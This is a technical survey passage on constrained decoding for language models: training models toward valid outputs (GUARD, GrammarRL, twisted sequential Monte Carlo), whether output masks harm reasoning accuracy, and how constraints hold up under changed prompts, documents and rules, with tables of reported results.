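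## Can a model be trained to prefer valid outputs?

Apart from the experiment that trained models to suit a type checker, every method so far leaves the model unchanged and corrects its output during or after generation. Training can change the model's probabilities in advance, so that its output needs less correction. If training raised Z for the working-day rule from 0.02 to 0.5, rejection sampling would take an average of two attempts instead of 50, and masking could misplace at most 50% of the probability instead of 98%.

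That limit applies to the difference between the masked output and the trained model's own target distribution, which may differ from the original model's. A model trained to answer every prompt with "2026-03-02" has a Z of 1 and no skew by this measure, but is useless. Training therefore has to raise Z while keeping the relative probabilities of the valid outputs.

### Why training alone gives no guarantee

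Training can make invalid outputs very rare, but it can't eliminate them. Kim, Thonet and colleagues point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) that fine-tuning never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so the trained model can still produce anything the original could. If the model breaks a rule once in 10,000 outputs, a service with a million requests a day returns about 100 invalid outputs daily.

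Suppose a rule bans the word "malaria". Fine-tuning on texts without the word makes it rarer only slowly, because the training data contains no examples of what to avoid. Masking guarantees that the word won't appear, but it doesn't lower the probability of earlier text that is likely to lead to it. In an example from Kim, Thonet and colleagues, masking doesn't change the probability of the opening "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of", although the target distribution would make it less likely.

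To match the target distribution exactly, a next-token model's probabilities would have to account exactly for future validity. Kim, Thonet and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general, assuming P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but hard to find.

In their proof, a model writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a rule accepts the text only if the solution is right. Under the target distribution, a puzzle can appear only if it has a solution. If a next-token model had this distribution, checking whether it gives a puzzle a probability above zero would show whether the puzzle has a solution. This check would be fast even for puzzles with no known fast test.

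The theorem allows an exact match for particular rules. For example, if a rule only fixes how a text begins, ordinary generation from that beginning already follows the target distribution.

### Training first, then filtering

Kim, Thonet and colleagues propose GUARD, which trains a model to approximate the target distribution and then uses it for rejection sampling. Rejecting invalid outputs guarantees that every accepted output is valid, and the training reduces the number of attempts needed. However, accepted outputs follow the trained model's relative probabilities, which may differ from the original model's.

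A second theorem describes this trade-off. Let A be the share of the trained model's outputs that the filter accepts, and let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target distribution. Then

D(trained model) = D(accepted outputs) + ln(1/A).

Neither term on the right can be negative, so reducing the trained model's divergence limits both the skew and the number of attempts.

For example, suppose training gives the three valid dates in the earlier table probabilities of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. Half of all attempts succeed, and the accepted dates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, compared with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the target. Their divergence from the target is 0.04 and ln(1/A) is 0.69, which add up to the trained model's divergence of 0.73. The original model's accepted outputs match the target, but its ln(1/A) is 3.91.

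One way to train such a model is to fine-tune it on the original model's valid outputs, but this discards most of the samples when valid outputs are rare. GUARD instead samples from the model as it trains. It discards the invalid outputs and raises the probability of each valid one in proportion to its target probability divided by its current probability. As the model improves, more of its samples are valid and can be used for training. To avoid a slow start, Kim, Thonet and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on valid outputs it had produced when prompted for them.

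They tested GUARD on two tasks in which the original model rarely produced a valid output.

| | Keyword | Happy ending |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2B | GPT-2, fine-tuned on short stories |
| Rule | a 30-token text must contain "amazing" | a story with a sad opening must end with a sentence that a classifier scores above 0.98 for joy |
| Accepted before training | 0.23% | 0.5% |
| Accepted after training | 41.6% | 30.6% |
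| Average attempts, before and after | 435 → 2.4 | 200 → 3.3 |

In the keyword task, the accepted texts had a divergence of 0.633 from the target. For comparison, Kim, Thonet and colleagues let the model write freely and forced "amazing" as the last token if the word hadn't appeared yet, which gave a divergence of 6.06.

Prompting for the keyword also raised the acceptance rate, but it made the texts more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the average similarity between two texts was 0.365 under the target distribution, 0.372 with GUARD and 0.488 with prompting. The prompted texts tended to be generic and to use "amazing" near the beginning. In the story task, the figures were 0.876, 0.868 and 0.956. A prompt that raises Z can still change which valid outputs are likely. This matters for stories or test cases, but less for data extraction, where there is usually one right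 answer.

Training for the keyword task used up to 800,000 samples. Each accepted text then took about 433 fewer samples, so the savings would match the samples used in training after roughly 1,850 accepted texts, not counting the computation for updating the model.

A developer who needs a closer match to the target can also reject some of the valid outputs that the trained model writes too often. In a test with a deliberately poor trained model, this halved the skew using 1.36 times the computation. A Markov chain that proposes a complete new output at each step needed ten times the computation for the same improvement. These figures are approximate because Kim, Thonet and colleagues estimated the skew only from where "amazing" appeared in the text.

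GUARD guarantees only that its outputs pass the filter. In the story task, an ending counts as happy if the classifier scores it highly enough, even if the classifier is wrong. The models were also small, and the experiments didn't test whether the trained models kept their other abilities.

### Why rewarding validity can reduce variety

A more common approach is reinforcement learning that rewards each correct output, often with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with GUARD, explains why this tends to make models more accurate but less varied.

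The reward doesn't determine how the model divides probability among the correct outputs. A model that always writes "2026-03-02" gets the full reward for the working-day rule. Kullback–Leibler divergence isn't symmetric, so whether the penalty prevents this depends on how it compares the model with the target distribution. The divergence is only ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, when averaged over the model's outputs, but it is infinite when averaged over the target's, because the model never writes the other two valid dates.

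Reinforcement learning with this penalty minimises the divergence averaged over the model's outputs, whereas GUARD minimises the divergence averaged over the target distribution's outputs. GUARD's version preserves variety, but spreading probability across every valid output can leave more of it on invalid ones. Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of divergences between the two, with a setting that controls the balance.

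The tests used mathematical proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a program can check. Settings close to GUARD's version gave the best chance, of all the methods compared, of finding at least one correct proof in 256 attempts. Settings close to ordinary reinforcement learning did best when the model had only one attempt. A system that can easily check many attempts therefore benefits from variety, but one that returns its first answer may not.

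### Rewarding the right choice among valid outputs

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) keeps the mask on during training. Every output the model generates is therefore valid, so rewarding validity would provide no training signal. The reward instead depends on which valid output the model generates.

One task is to translate English into glosses, which are capitalised words that represent signs in a sign language. In one example, the model gave "THE" a probability of 82% and began with it. The mask allowed this because some glosses begin with those letters, but it then forced the model to complete one of them. The model wrote "THEREFORE-DESC", using tokens to which it gave probabilities near zero.

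Beam search, which compares several partial outputs, avoided this mistake but replaced three meaningful words with the generic gloss "X". The original model assigned this output almost as high a probability as the correct one, so choosing the most probable valid output wouldn't have fixed the problem.

GrammarRL therefore combines two rewards, both computed by a frozen copy of the original model without the mask:

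- **Direct reward:** the average log probability per token of the output, given the input. This penalises "THEREFORE-DESC".
- **Reverse reward:** the average log probability per token of the input, given the output. This penalises "X", from which the model can't reconstruct the sentence.

The mask must be off for the direct reward because rescaling would hide how much probability the model originally gave to valid tokens. If the mask leaves only one token, that token's masked probability is 1, however low its probability was without the mask.

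For each input, the model samples three outputs under the mask, and beam search adds a fourth. Training makes an output more likely if it scores above the average of the other three, and less likely if it scores below. A penalty keeps the model close to the original. The method needs no correct answers for its 2,000 to 4,000 training inputs, although the prompts include 1 to 20 worked examples.

Each reward is easy to exploit when used alone. In a task of extracting names into JSON fields, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained only on the direct reward left empty 24% of the fields that should have been filled, compared with 9% before training, and although an empty field is valid and likely, it is useless. When trained only on the reverse reward, the model left just 2% of these fields empty, but it was less accurate than with the direct reward, probably because it filled fields with wrong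 names.

The table compares GrammarRL with masking alone on Llama models of three sizes. Both methods always take the most probable permitted token. Scores run from 0 to 100. For glosses, they measure word overlap with a reference translation, and for the other tasks they combine precision and recall.

| Task and model size | Masking | Masking with beam search | GrammarRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glosses, 1B | 34.2 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
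| Glosses, 3B | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| Glosses, 8B | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
| Classifying abstracts, 1B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| Classifying abstracts, 3B | 44.2 | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| Classifying abstracts, 8B | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| Extracting names, 1B | 43.5 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| Extracting names, 3B | 68.1 | 81.9 | 81.2 |
| Extracting names, 8B | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

GrammarRL beat masking alone in every case, by an average of 9.8 points. For extracting names, beam search did better than GrammarRL without any training. Its lead was seven points with the largest model, though Tuccio and colleagues call the advantage slight. They trained each version only once, so a small gain, such as the one point for classifying abstracts with the 1B model, could be due to chance.

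With the 1B model, GrammarRL was far better for glosses than methods that generate ten weighted outputs, about equal to sequential Monte Carlo for names, and worse than importance sampling for abstracts (40.0 versus 44.2). The importance sampling used the reverse reward to weight its outputs, so for long abstracts this reward seems more useful for choosing between finished outputs than for training.

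### Learning from weighted samples

In *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Kim, Nam and Lee (2025) retrain the model to make sequential Monte Carlo easier. A twist function, which scores partial outputs to steer the particles, must learn from examples of good complete outputs, and it has little to learn from if the model almost never writes any.

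The method alternates between training the model and training the twist function. Sequential Monte Carlo generates outputs with the current model and twist function, and the model trains on them. The program then trains a new twist function for the updated model and adjusts the scoring for the changed probabilities, so the target distribution stays the one defined by the original model.

The test used a small model, with about 107 million parameters, that writes children's stories. The target was toxic stories because the model rarely writes them. A story's score was a classifier's toxicity probability raised to the tenth power, so a probability of 0.9 gave a score of 0.35 and one of 0.5 gave 0.001. Rejection sampling accepted about one in 1,700 stories. The accepted stories had an average toxicity of 0.913, compared with 0.010 for the original model's stories.

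The method used 100 particles in training and 50 in testing. The distribution it drew particles from had a divergence from the target of 7.971 before retraining, 7.030 after one round and 7.016 after two, so the second round barely helped.

The overall improvement is also less impressive than it looks. The acceptance rate of 0.06% implies that the original model's divergence was at most ln(1/0.0006), or about 7.4, if the reported figures use natural logarithms. By this measure, the first twist function made the starting point worse, and the retrained versions weren't clearly better than the original model.

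Kim, Nam and Lee nevertheless report that with each round the finished samples came closer to the target in both toxicity and variety, and that later rounds needed fewer particles. They also report better results than those from two common ways of fine-tuning the model directly.

The classifier was unreliable. It often reacted to single words, and it gave a toxicity score of 0.94 to a story about a cat that liked to spray water with her tail. Kim, Nam and Lee deliberately treat its score as correct. In a real application, however, the model would learn the classifier's mistakes from its own samples and keep them even if the developer later replaced the classifier.

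### When training is worth it

| | GUARD | GrammarRL | Self-distilled sequential Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | yes, from the filter | yes, from the mask, if generation finishes | none in the test, which used a graded score |
| Computation per answer | 2.4 to 3.3 attempts on average | one masked output | 50 particles |
| Variety | close to the target distribution | not measured | reportedly closer to the target each round |
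| If the rule changes | change the filter, retrain for speed | change the mask, retrain for quality | retrain the model and the twist function |

GUARD and GrammarRL can still guarantee valid outputs under a new rule, because the filter or mask can enforce it immediately, but the benefit of training may disappear. A model trained to write "amazing" would probably need many more attempts if the required word became "restaurant", and Tuccio and colleagues say that a new grammar requires new training.

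Training therefore makes most sense for a fixed rule that a system applies many times and the model often breaks. Training saves little time when the model rarely breaks the rule. At the 3.5% failure rate that Verma measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, rejection sampling would need an average of only 1.04 attempts per valid output.

If the rule can be checked only on complete outputs, GUARD is the better fit, because GrammarRL needs a mask. Tuccio and colleagues also suggest combining training with sampling, by using a model trained with GrammarRL to supply the particles for sequential Monte Carlo. This might reduce the number of particles needed, but they haven't tested it.

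## Does a required output format make reasoning worse?

Models usually solve problems better when they write out the steps before the answer. A model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so writing the steps gives it more computation, along with intermediate results to build on. A required format can interfere by leaving no room for steps, forcing them into an awkward form, or letting the answer come first. Researchers disagree about whether masking does further harm.

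### Formats that crowd out the steps

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, found that stricter format requirements generally lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems.

| Model | Prose | JSON, any fields | JSON, fields specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
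| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

None of these runs used a mask, so the drops came from the prompt. Broken JSON explains part of Claude 3 Haiku's score, but GPT-3.5 made almost no such errors. The scores also varied widely with the wording of the prompt.

Tam and colleagues also tested JSON mode, which does not enforce a schema. On a task that required joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 in JSON mode put the answer before the reasoning in every reply, so the reasoning came too late to help. A mask for a full schema can prevent this by fixing the order of the fields. On all three reasoning tasks, the newer GPT-4o mini scored higher when the schema was enforced than when it was only asked for the format, though two of the differences were small. On GSM8K, it scored 91.7% with the schema enforced,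 87.2% when only asked for the format, and 94.6% when answering in prose.

On classification tasks, by contrast, JSON mode often did as well as prose, and it clearly helped Gemini 1.5 Flash choose a diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases.

Some formats permit no reasoning. Banerjee and colleagues published a method called CRANE in 2025 to address this problem. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) summarises their theoretical argument that a grammar that permits only finitely many outputs, and no reasoning, reduces what a model can compute. CRANE therefore lets the model reason freely and applies the grammar only between special markers.

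A required format can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Suffix-Constrained Greedy Search Algorithms for Causal Language Models*, Hammal, Zweigenbaum and Corro (2026) made a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model answer immediately, and its GSM8K score fell from 84.9% to 16.1%. Its score on multiple-choice science questions, which need fewer steps, fell only from 83.7% to 79.5%. A prompt that got the model to write only the answer would probably lower its scores by similar amounts without any mask.

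### What a masked step costs

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* attributes the loss mainly to the mask. In its example, a model must solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and reply in the form `{"answer": "..."}`. Without the mask, the model would start with a word such as "Ok". It gives the opening brace little probability, so the mask has to force it. The paper argues that a series of forced, unlikely tokens produces text the model would rarely write, and that the model chooses later tokens less well after such text. The masked model answers 27, the value of 2x − 1, instead of 14.

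The paper measures the cost of each step by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the masked probabilities q and the model's own probabilities p. Since q/p is 1/F for every permitted token, where F is the feasible mass, the cost is

Σ q(t | x) × ln(q(t | x) / p(t | x)) = ln(1/F) = −ln F.

Each step adds −ln F to an output's total, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A step adds 0 nats if F is 1, 0.7 if F is 0.5, and 4.6 if F is 0.01. The average total over masked outputs equals the divergence between the masked distribution and the model's own distribution over complete outputs.

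A large divergence from the unconstrained model doesn't necessarily mean worse answers, because much of it may reflect only that the model would have written prose instead of JSON. Any method that produces only admissible outputs has a divergence of at least ln(1/Z), where Z is the unconstrained model's chance of writing something admissible. Even the target distribution diverges by this much. In the earlier working-day example, Z is 0.02, so the minimum is 3.9 nats.

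The paper also shows that strict accuracy, which counts an answer only if it is correct and in the right format, can't change by more than the square root of half the total cost. For 4.6 nats, this bound is 1.5, which guarantees nothing because accuracy can't change by more than 1. When the cost is small, the bound limits gains as much as losses.

### Writing a free draft first

The paper's remedy, Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding, uses the same mask but adds a step before it. The model first answers the question freely. The program then adds this draft to the prompt, and the same model or another one writes the final output under the mask. With the draft in the prompt, the model gives the required tokens a higher probability, so the mask changes the model's probabilities less.

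The table shows strict accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems. The 1B model is Llama 3.2, and the others are versions of Qwen2.5.

| Model | GSM8K: prompt only | Mask | Draft, then mask | MATH-500: prompt only | Mask | Draft, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7.5 | 15.2 | 39.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| 1.5B | 13.3 | 49.4 | 73.9 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| 7B | 80.1 | 81.6 | 91.3 | 40.4 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
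| 14B | 91.1 | 86.4 | 95.2 | 47.0 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Drafting improved on plain masking for every model and task in the paper. For the 7B model on MATH-500, drafting increased running time by only about 13%. It also raised the feasible mass from 0.46 to 0.82 for the 1B model and from 0.79 to 0.87 for the 14B model.

A draft also gives the model more room to reason, so these results don't prove that low feasible mass caused the original errors. On MATH-500 with equal token budgets, the 1.5B model's gain from drafting shrank from 23 points to 3, although the drafts may have been too short for some problems. Feasible mass was an imperfect guide to correctness. With five drafts per problem, choosing the one with the highest feasible mass gave the 3B model a score of 47%, compared with 50% for a majority vote.

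The conversion also loses some correct answers. In the four models examined in the paper, 73% to 84% of correct drafts led to a correct final output. The models almost never corrected a wrong draft.

### The same formula as an argument for masking

Nguyen and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion with the same mathematics. They fix the prompt and the reasoning, and compare the probability of the correct answer w* with and without the mask. If the constraint admits w*, the earlier formula for masked outputs gives

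masked(w*) = P(w*) / (F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₙ) ≥ P(w*).

Each feasible mass is at most 1, so the mask can't lower the correct answer's probability, and it raises that probability if it removes any token the model might have chosen along the answer's path.

The mask raises the log probability of the correct answer by the sum of −ln F along its path. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* treats the same sum as a penalty.

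Suppose a model has finished reasoning and must write its answer in JSON. It has a 60% chance of writing the correct answer in valid JSON, a 20% chance of writing a wrong answer in valid JSON, and a 20% chance of starting with a Markdown mark that the parser rejects. The mask removes the Markdown mark, so the feasible mass at that step is 0.8. The masked distribution diverges from the original by −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats, but the chance of a correct answer rises from 60% to 75%. The chance of a wrong answer in valid JSON also rises, from 20% to 25%.

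The theorem compares masking with no masking, so it doesn't show that masking is the best way to enforce a rule. Masking biases the choice among valid outputs, which can make a wrong answer more likely than it is under the target distribution.

### Three kinds of constraint

Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Ten worked on the problems, and the largest only extracted answers from other models' text. Each comparison kept the prompt and required format the same, with and without the mask.

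Constraints can be divided into three kinds. A format constraint enforces a JSON structure but permits any text as the answer. A validity constraint also limits the answer, for example to a whole number from 0 to 999. A reasoning constraint controls how the model reasons.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the last-letter task, with four names per question. The model either wrote its reasoning in a JSON field or reasoned freely and put only the answer in JSON. Each cell lists the scores with no mask, with a format constraint, and with a validity constraint added.

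| Model | Reasoning inside JSON | Free reasoning, then JSON |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0 / 1.8 / 2.0 | 53.6 / 53.6 / 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 / 35.8 / 43.8 | 42.5 / 42.6 / 56.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.6 / 75.6 / 79.6 | 72.0 / 72.0 / 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 90.4 / 92.7 / 93.3 | 93.9 / 94.7 / 95.7 |

The mask never lowered a score, but models often did worse when they reasoned inside JSON than when they reasoned freely, even with the same constraints on the answer. The difference was 69 points for Llama 3 8B but only about two for Qwen3.5 27B, and Qwen3 8B did slightly better inside JSON.

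Some of the largest gains from masking come mostly from making replies parseable. When Gemma 2 9B reasoned inside JSON on GSM8K, masking raised its score from 0% to 86.7%, because almost none of its unmasked replies had the exact form required and Nguyen and colleagues marked any reply without that form as wrong. A parser that accepted Markdown marks or surrounding text might have recovered many of the answers.

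The largest gain from a validity constraint was 17.4 percentage points, for Llama 3 8B with free reasoning. The constraint required an answer of exactly four letters. In one example, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but then answered "oya". With the constraint, it answered "oyaa".

Such a constraint helps only if the developer knows something about the answer in advance. It can also hide errors, because a wrong four-letter answer looks as plausible as a correct one, while a simple length check would have caught a three-letter answer.

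### When the theorem applies

The theorem requires the constraint to allow the correct answer. If the mask covers the whole reply, it must allow every reply that the test would count as correct. Each correct reply then keeps at least its original probability, so accuracy can't fall. The condition fails if the test also accepts correct answers in prose, because the mask removes those replies. Incomplete type checkers cause the same kind of loss when they reject correct programs.

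Much of the disagreement comes from how studies score correct answers in the wrong format. To separate the effects of prompt and mask, *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* counted correct answers from unmasked runs even if the format was wrong. By this measure, the 7B model scored 71.4% on MATH-500 with a plain prompt, 71.2% when the prompt described the JSON format, and 43.6% with the mask, so the mask lowered the score by almost 28 points. When invalid JSON counted as wrong, prompting alone scored 40.4%, about three points below the mask. By this stricter measure, masking did at least as well as prompting alone in 18 of the paper's 24 combinations of model and task.

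The strict measure is the right one for software that rejects invalid JSON. But the lenient measure shows that the model could solve many problems it got wrong under the mask, so it is useful to let it reason freely first.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, also gave credit for correct answers in the wrong format, but found a much smaller effect from masking. They tested six open models on maths, science and logic problems in four formats. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and adding the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 showed one when the format was requested without the mask.

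Some losses are much larger than the averages. With JSON on MATH-500, Qwen3 32B lost 6.8 points from the prompt alone and 12.7 with the mask. The mask made the loss worse for four of the six open models in this setting. One possible cause is that the mask blocks the model's usual way of writing the answer. Mathematical notation such as `\sqrt{13}` uses single backslashes, but JSON requires a double backslash for every literal backslash in a string.

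Newer commercial models mostly avoided the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost nothing on average when the prompt asked for a format. Adding a JSON mask made little difference, but GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on MATH-500 with an XML mask, which Lee and colleagues treat as a fault specific to that model. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. The size of the problem therefore depends on the model and task.

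The theorem also assumes the same prompt with and without the mask. This makes the comparison fair but doesn't ensure a good result. Lee and colleagues left out runs that used a mask without mentioning the format in the prompt, because the output was incoherent. Without the mask, a model given such a prompt would almost never write the correct answer in JSON, and raising a probability close to zero may not help much.

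A mask can also conflict with the prompt. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, the 1.5B model's GSM8K score fell from 49.4% to 45.9% when the schema required the answer to be a whole number instead of a string. The paper's published prompt for this task specifies a string. If the masked runs also used that prompt, the mask prevented the model from following it.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the constraint doesn't change the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens when it does, by forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step". This usually made little difference or helped slightly. But on problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, Qwen3.5 4B's score fell from 62.2% to 55.6%. Forcing an opening removes every solution that starts differently, including correct ones. Scores varied by several points between runs, so the size of the drop is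 uncertain.

### Reason freely, then constrain the answer

Most of this evidence supports letting the model reason in ordinary text and applying the mask only to the final answer. Hammal and colleagues call this suffix-constrained generation. The reply can begin with any text but must end with an answer in a fixed form, such as "The answer is: 576".

An ordinary mask can't enforce this rule well, because any token could be part of the free text. The mask therefore permits everything except ending the reply too early. In preliminary tests, when a model didn't give its answer in the required form, it kept writing until it reached the length limit.

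The simplest solution is to let the model write freely until it produces the end token, then remove that token and have the model continue under a mask that permits only the answer template. With this method, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 87.7% on GSM8K, compared with 84.9% for free text. On four other tasks, its scores were within one point of those for free text.

The improvement probably comes more from extracting the answer correctly than from better reasoning. When the model answered in free text, Hammal and colleagues took the last number as its answer. In one case, the model correctly wrote "you can make 576 hash browns out of 96 potatoes", and the program extracted 96 instead of 576.

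The two-stage method fails if the free text reaches the length limit before the model gives an answer. Hammal and colleagues therefore developed a method that keeps a second version of the reply, which has already switched to the answer template. As the free text grows, the program compares the probabilities of the most likely next token and the most likely token that could start the template. If the difference is small, switching is natural at that point, and the program can replace the second version with one that switches there. If the free text runs too long, the program still has a usable answer.

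The program has to choose among the possible switching points. Choosing the one with the smallest difference often cut the reasoning short, and the GSM8K score fell to 38.0%. Choosing the last one gave 87.7%, the same as the two-stage method.

In Nguyen and colleagues' version with free reasoning, the mask also starts when the model would otherwise end its reply. This version adds fewer than 15 tokens. A second model can also extract the answer, but this requires another call. If an application requires JSON from the first token, as many tool calls do, a developer can generate the draft in a separate call. If everything has to fit in one JSON object, the schema should put the reasoning field before the answer.

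Constraining only the final answer can still lower accuracy. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* tested a small DeepSeek model trained to reason before answering. The model scored 63.2% on MATH-500 without constraints but 51.2% when a mask applied only to the final answer. When a Qwen model of the same size wrote the final output from the DeepSeek model's draft, the score was 62.6%. The DeepSeek model may have been bad at writing the required format, in which case using a different model for the final step is a sensible fix.

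For some tasks, free reasoning isn't worth the extra tokens. A version of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model without instruction training scored 38.3% on the multiple-choice science questions when it wrote freely, partly because it sometimes rambled until it reached the length limit. It scored 72.7% when a mask made it choose a letter immediately.

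## Does the control hold when inputs, rules or models change?

Most of the tests so far used prompts, rules and models much like the ones each method was built for. In practice, people word requests in unexpected ways, catalogues gain and lose entries, and providers replace their models. Researchers call it a distribution shift when the conditions a method is used in differ from those it was developed in.

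An unusual prompt can't make an exact mask accept an invalid output, because the program computes the mask only from the rule and the output so far. A correct mask for the working days of 2026 permits the same 261 dates whether the user writes in English, Finnish or gibberish. But the prompt affects the model's probability for each date, so an unfamiliar prompt can lead the model to choose the wrong date. It can also make the model more likely to reach the length limit before it finishes.

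Learned parts, such as judges and estimates of future validity, are less dependable, because their accuracy can fall on inputs unlike their training examples.

### New wording and new kinds of document

Verbatim copying is a useful test case because the rule is exact but a program can't easily enforce it without a learned component. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models to reproduce contract clauses, passages from scientific articles, pieces of code and random keys, character for character. The models sometimes replaced a token with a plausible alternative, such as "Ipv" for "IPv" in the middle of a key, and sometimes kept copying after the passage had ended.

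A mask can restrict the model to text from the source document, but it can't determine which passage the user wants. On contracts, where the clauses had to appear inside JSON strings, the same models scored 0% with one such mask and 14% without it. This result is an extreme case of an incomplete checker blocking correct outputs.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, CopyGen, leaves the language model unchanged and adds three small trained components. The first decides when to start copying, and the second proposes how many tokens to copy. The third checks the proposed tokens one at a time, using the margin

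Δ = source token's score − highest score of any other token.

Correctly copied tokens usually have a large positive margin, while errors have margins near zero. The third component adds a learned correction to each margin. The correction tends to be positive where the model might drift from the source and negative where the passage should end. The program copies tokens until a corrected margin is zero or less. The original margin for "IPv" was just below zero, but the correction raised it above zero, so the program copied the token.

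CopyGen raised the share of exact copies from 51.9% to 70.3%, averaged over three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On code, however, the mask scored higher, with 89% against CopyGen's 83%.

Zhang and colleagues tested new wording by changing only the prompt and keeping the components they had trained for Qwen3-8B. They used two paraphrases and a new format that required tags around the answer. Each cell gives the percentage of exact copies, first without CopyGen and then with it.

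| Prompt | Contracts | Articles | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.3 → 34.8 | 77.2 → 86.2 | 80.4 → 96.5 |
| Paraphrase A | 14.9 → 37.6 | 77.9 → 86.2 | 71.2 → 84.7 |
| Paraphrase B | 16.3 → 34.0 | 55.9 → 75.2 | 89.5 → 97.4 |
| New format | 16.3 → 33.3 | 73.8 → 78.6 | 89.1 → 95.2 |

CopyGen helped in all nine cases with reworded prompts, by an average of 13.04 percentage points, compared with 14.5 for the original prompts. The final scores were less stable. Paraphrase B lowered CopyGen's score on articles by 11 points, and paraphrase A lowered its score on code by 12. The unaided model also did worse on those prompts, and CopyGen didn't remove that sensitivity to wording.

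When Zhang and colleagues trained CopyGen's components on two of the three document types and tested them on the third, the components kept a little over half of their benefit on average. Qwen3-8B's scores on articles and code were within two points of its scores after training on the same type, but its score on contracts was 16.3%, the same as without CopyGen. Ministral-8B scored 69% on articles, compared with 88% after training on articles and 41% without CopyGen. The tests didn't include scanning errors or documents in several languages, which could cause larger losses.

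### When none of the permitted answers is right

Exact rules can fail on unfamiliar inputs in another way. Suppose a clinic uses a model to sort messages into "appointment", "billing" or "prescription", and someone writes to report a broken lift. Without a constraint, the model has a 90% chance of replying that no category fits, a 6% chance of choosing "appointment", 3% for "billing" and 1% for "prescription". The mask removes the first option and rescales the others to 60%, 30% and 10%. The software then receives "appointment", with no sign that the model would probably have rejected all three categories.

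The same forced choice occurs when a schema requires a date of birth that the document doesn't contain. *PhantomFill* (2026), a study of how models invent such entries, points out that constrained decoding builds this conflict into the software that runs the model. A prompt that tells the model to leave unknown fields empty can't help if the mask forbids an empty field. According to the paper, earlier research on whether models decline unanswerable questions used free text, so it didn't test whether the output format stops them from declining.

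The obvious remedy is to permit an answer such as "none of these", and the prompt should explain when to use it. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), which concerns multiple-choice questions with no correct option, distinguishes telling the model to abstain if it is unsure from telling it to abstain if none of the choices is correct. In the clinic example, the model may be quite sure that no category fits, so the first instruction wouldn't cover the case.

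Models don't always use such an option when they have one. *CogEEGAgent* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that analyses EEG recordings of the brain's electrical activity. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reads a request and fills in three fields: an action, one of ten prepared analyses or "none", and a reason. Ordinary software then runs the analysis, so the model's main job is to choose the right one or decline.

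Hou and colleagues tested the system three times on each of 40 valid requests and 20 requests it should decline. The model chose the right analysis for 39 of the 40 valid requests. A keyword-matching program got 33 right, and a simple classifier trained on 40 separately worded requests got 34.

Much of the gap between the model and the keyword program came from paraphrased requests. Both handled every explicitly worded request correctly, but on paraphrased requests the model was right in all 30 runs and the keyword program in 21. The overall differences weren't statistically significant, though. The training and test requests also came from the same designer, so the test requests may resemble the training requests more than real users' requests would.

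The model was much worse at declining. With only the schema as a safeguard, the system approved an analysis in 26 of the 60 runs that should have ended in a refusal. These included all 12 runs where the request was for an analysis the system didn't offer, and all 12 where the request left out a condition needed for the comparison. Hou and colleagues then added fixed checks on the request and the chosen analysis, including a keyword search for analyses that the system lacks. With these checks, the system declined in all 60 runs.

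The designers could see these requests while building the system, so a second test is more informative. Another language model wrote 21 new requests from short descriptions. The system correctly refused 12 requests with faults that the checks targeted, such as an unavailable analysis. But it chose an analysis for all three requests that were too vague, although it had declined every vague request in the first test. It produced no report for these three only because earlier requests had used up the analyses it chose, so some could have gone through in a different order. Three requests are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that a perfect score on familiar wording may not carry over to new wording.

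Consistency checks also can't detect whether a valid choice is the one the user wanted. In tests by Hou and colleagues, the checks blocked all 200 choices that had been altered so that their parts contradicted each other, but accepted all 40 in which another valid analysis had replaced the right one.

### When the rule goes out of date

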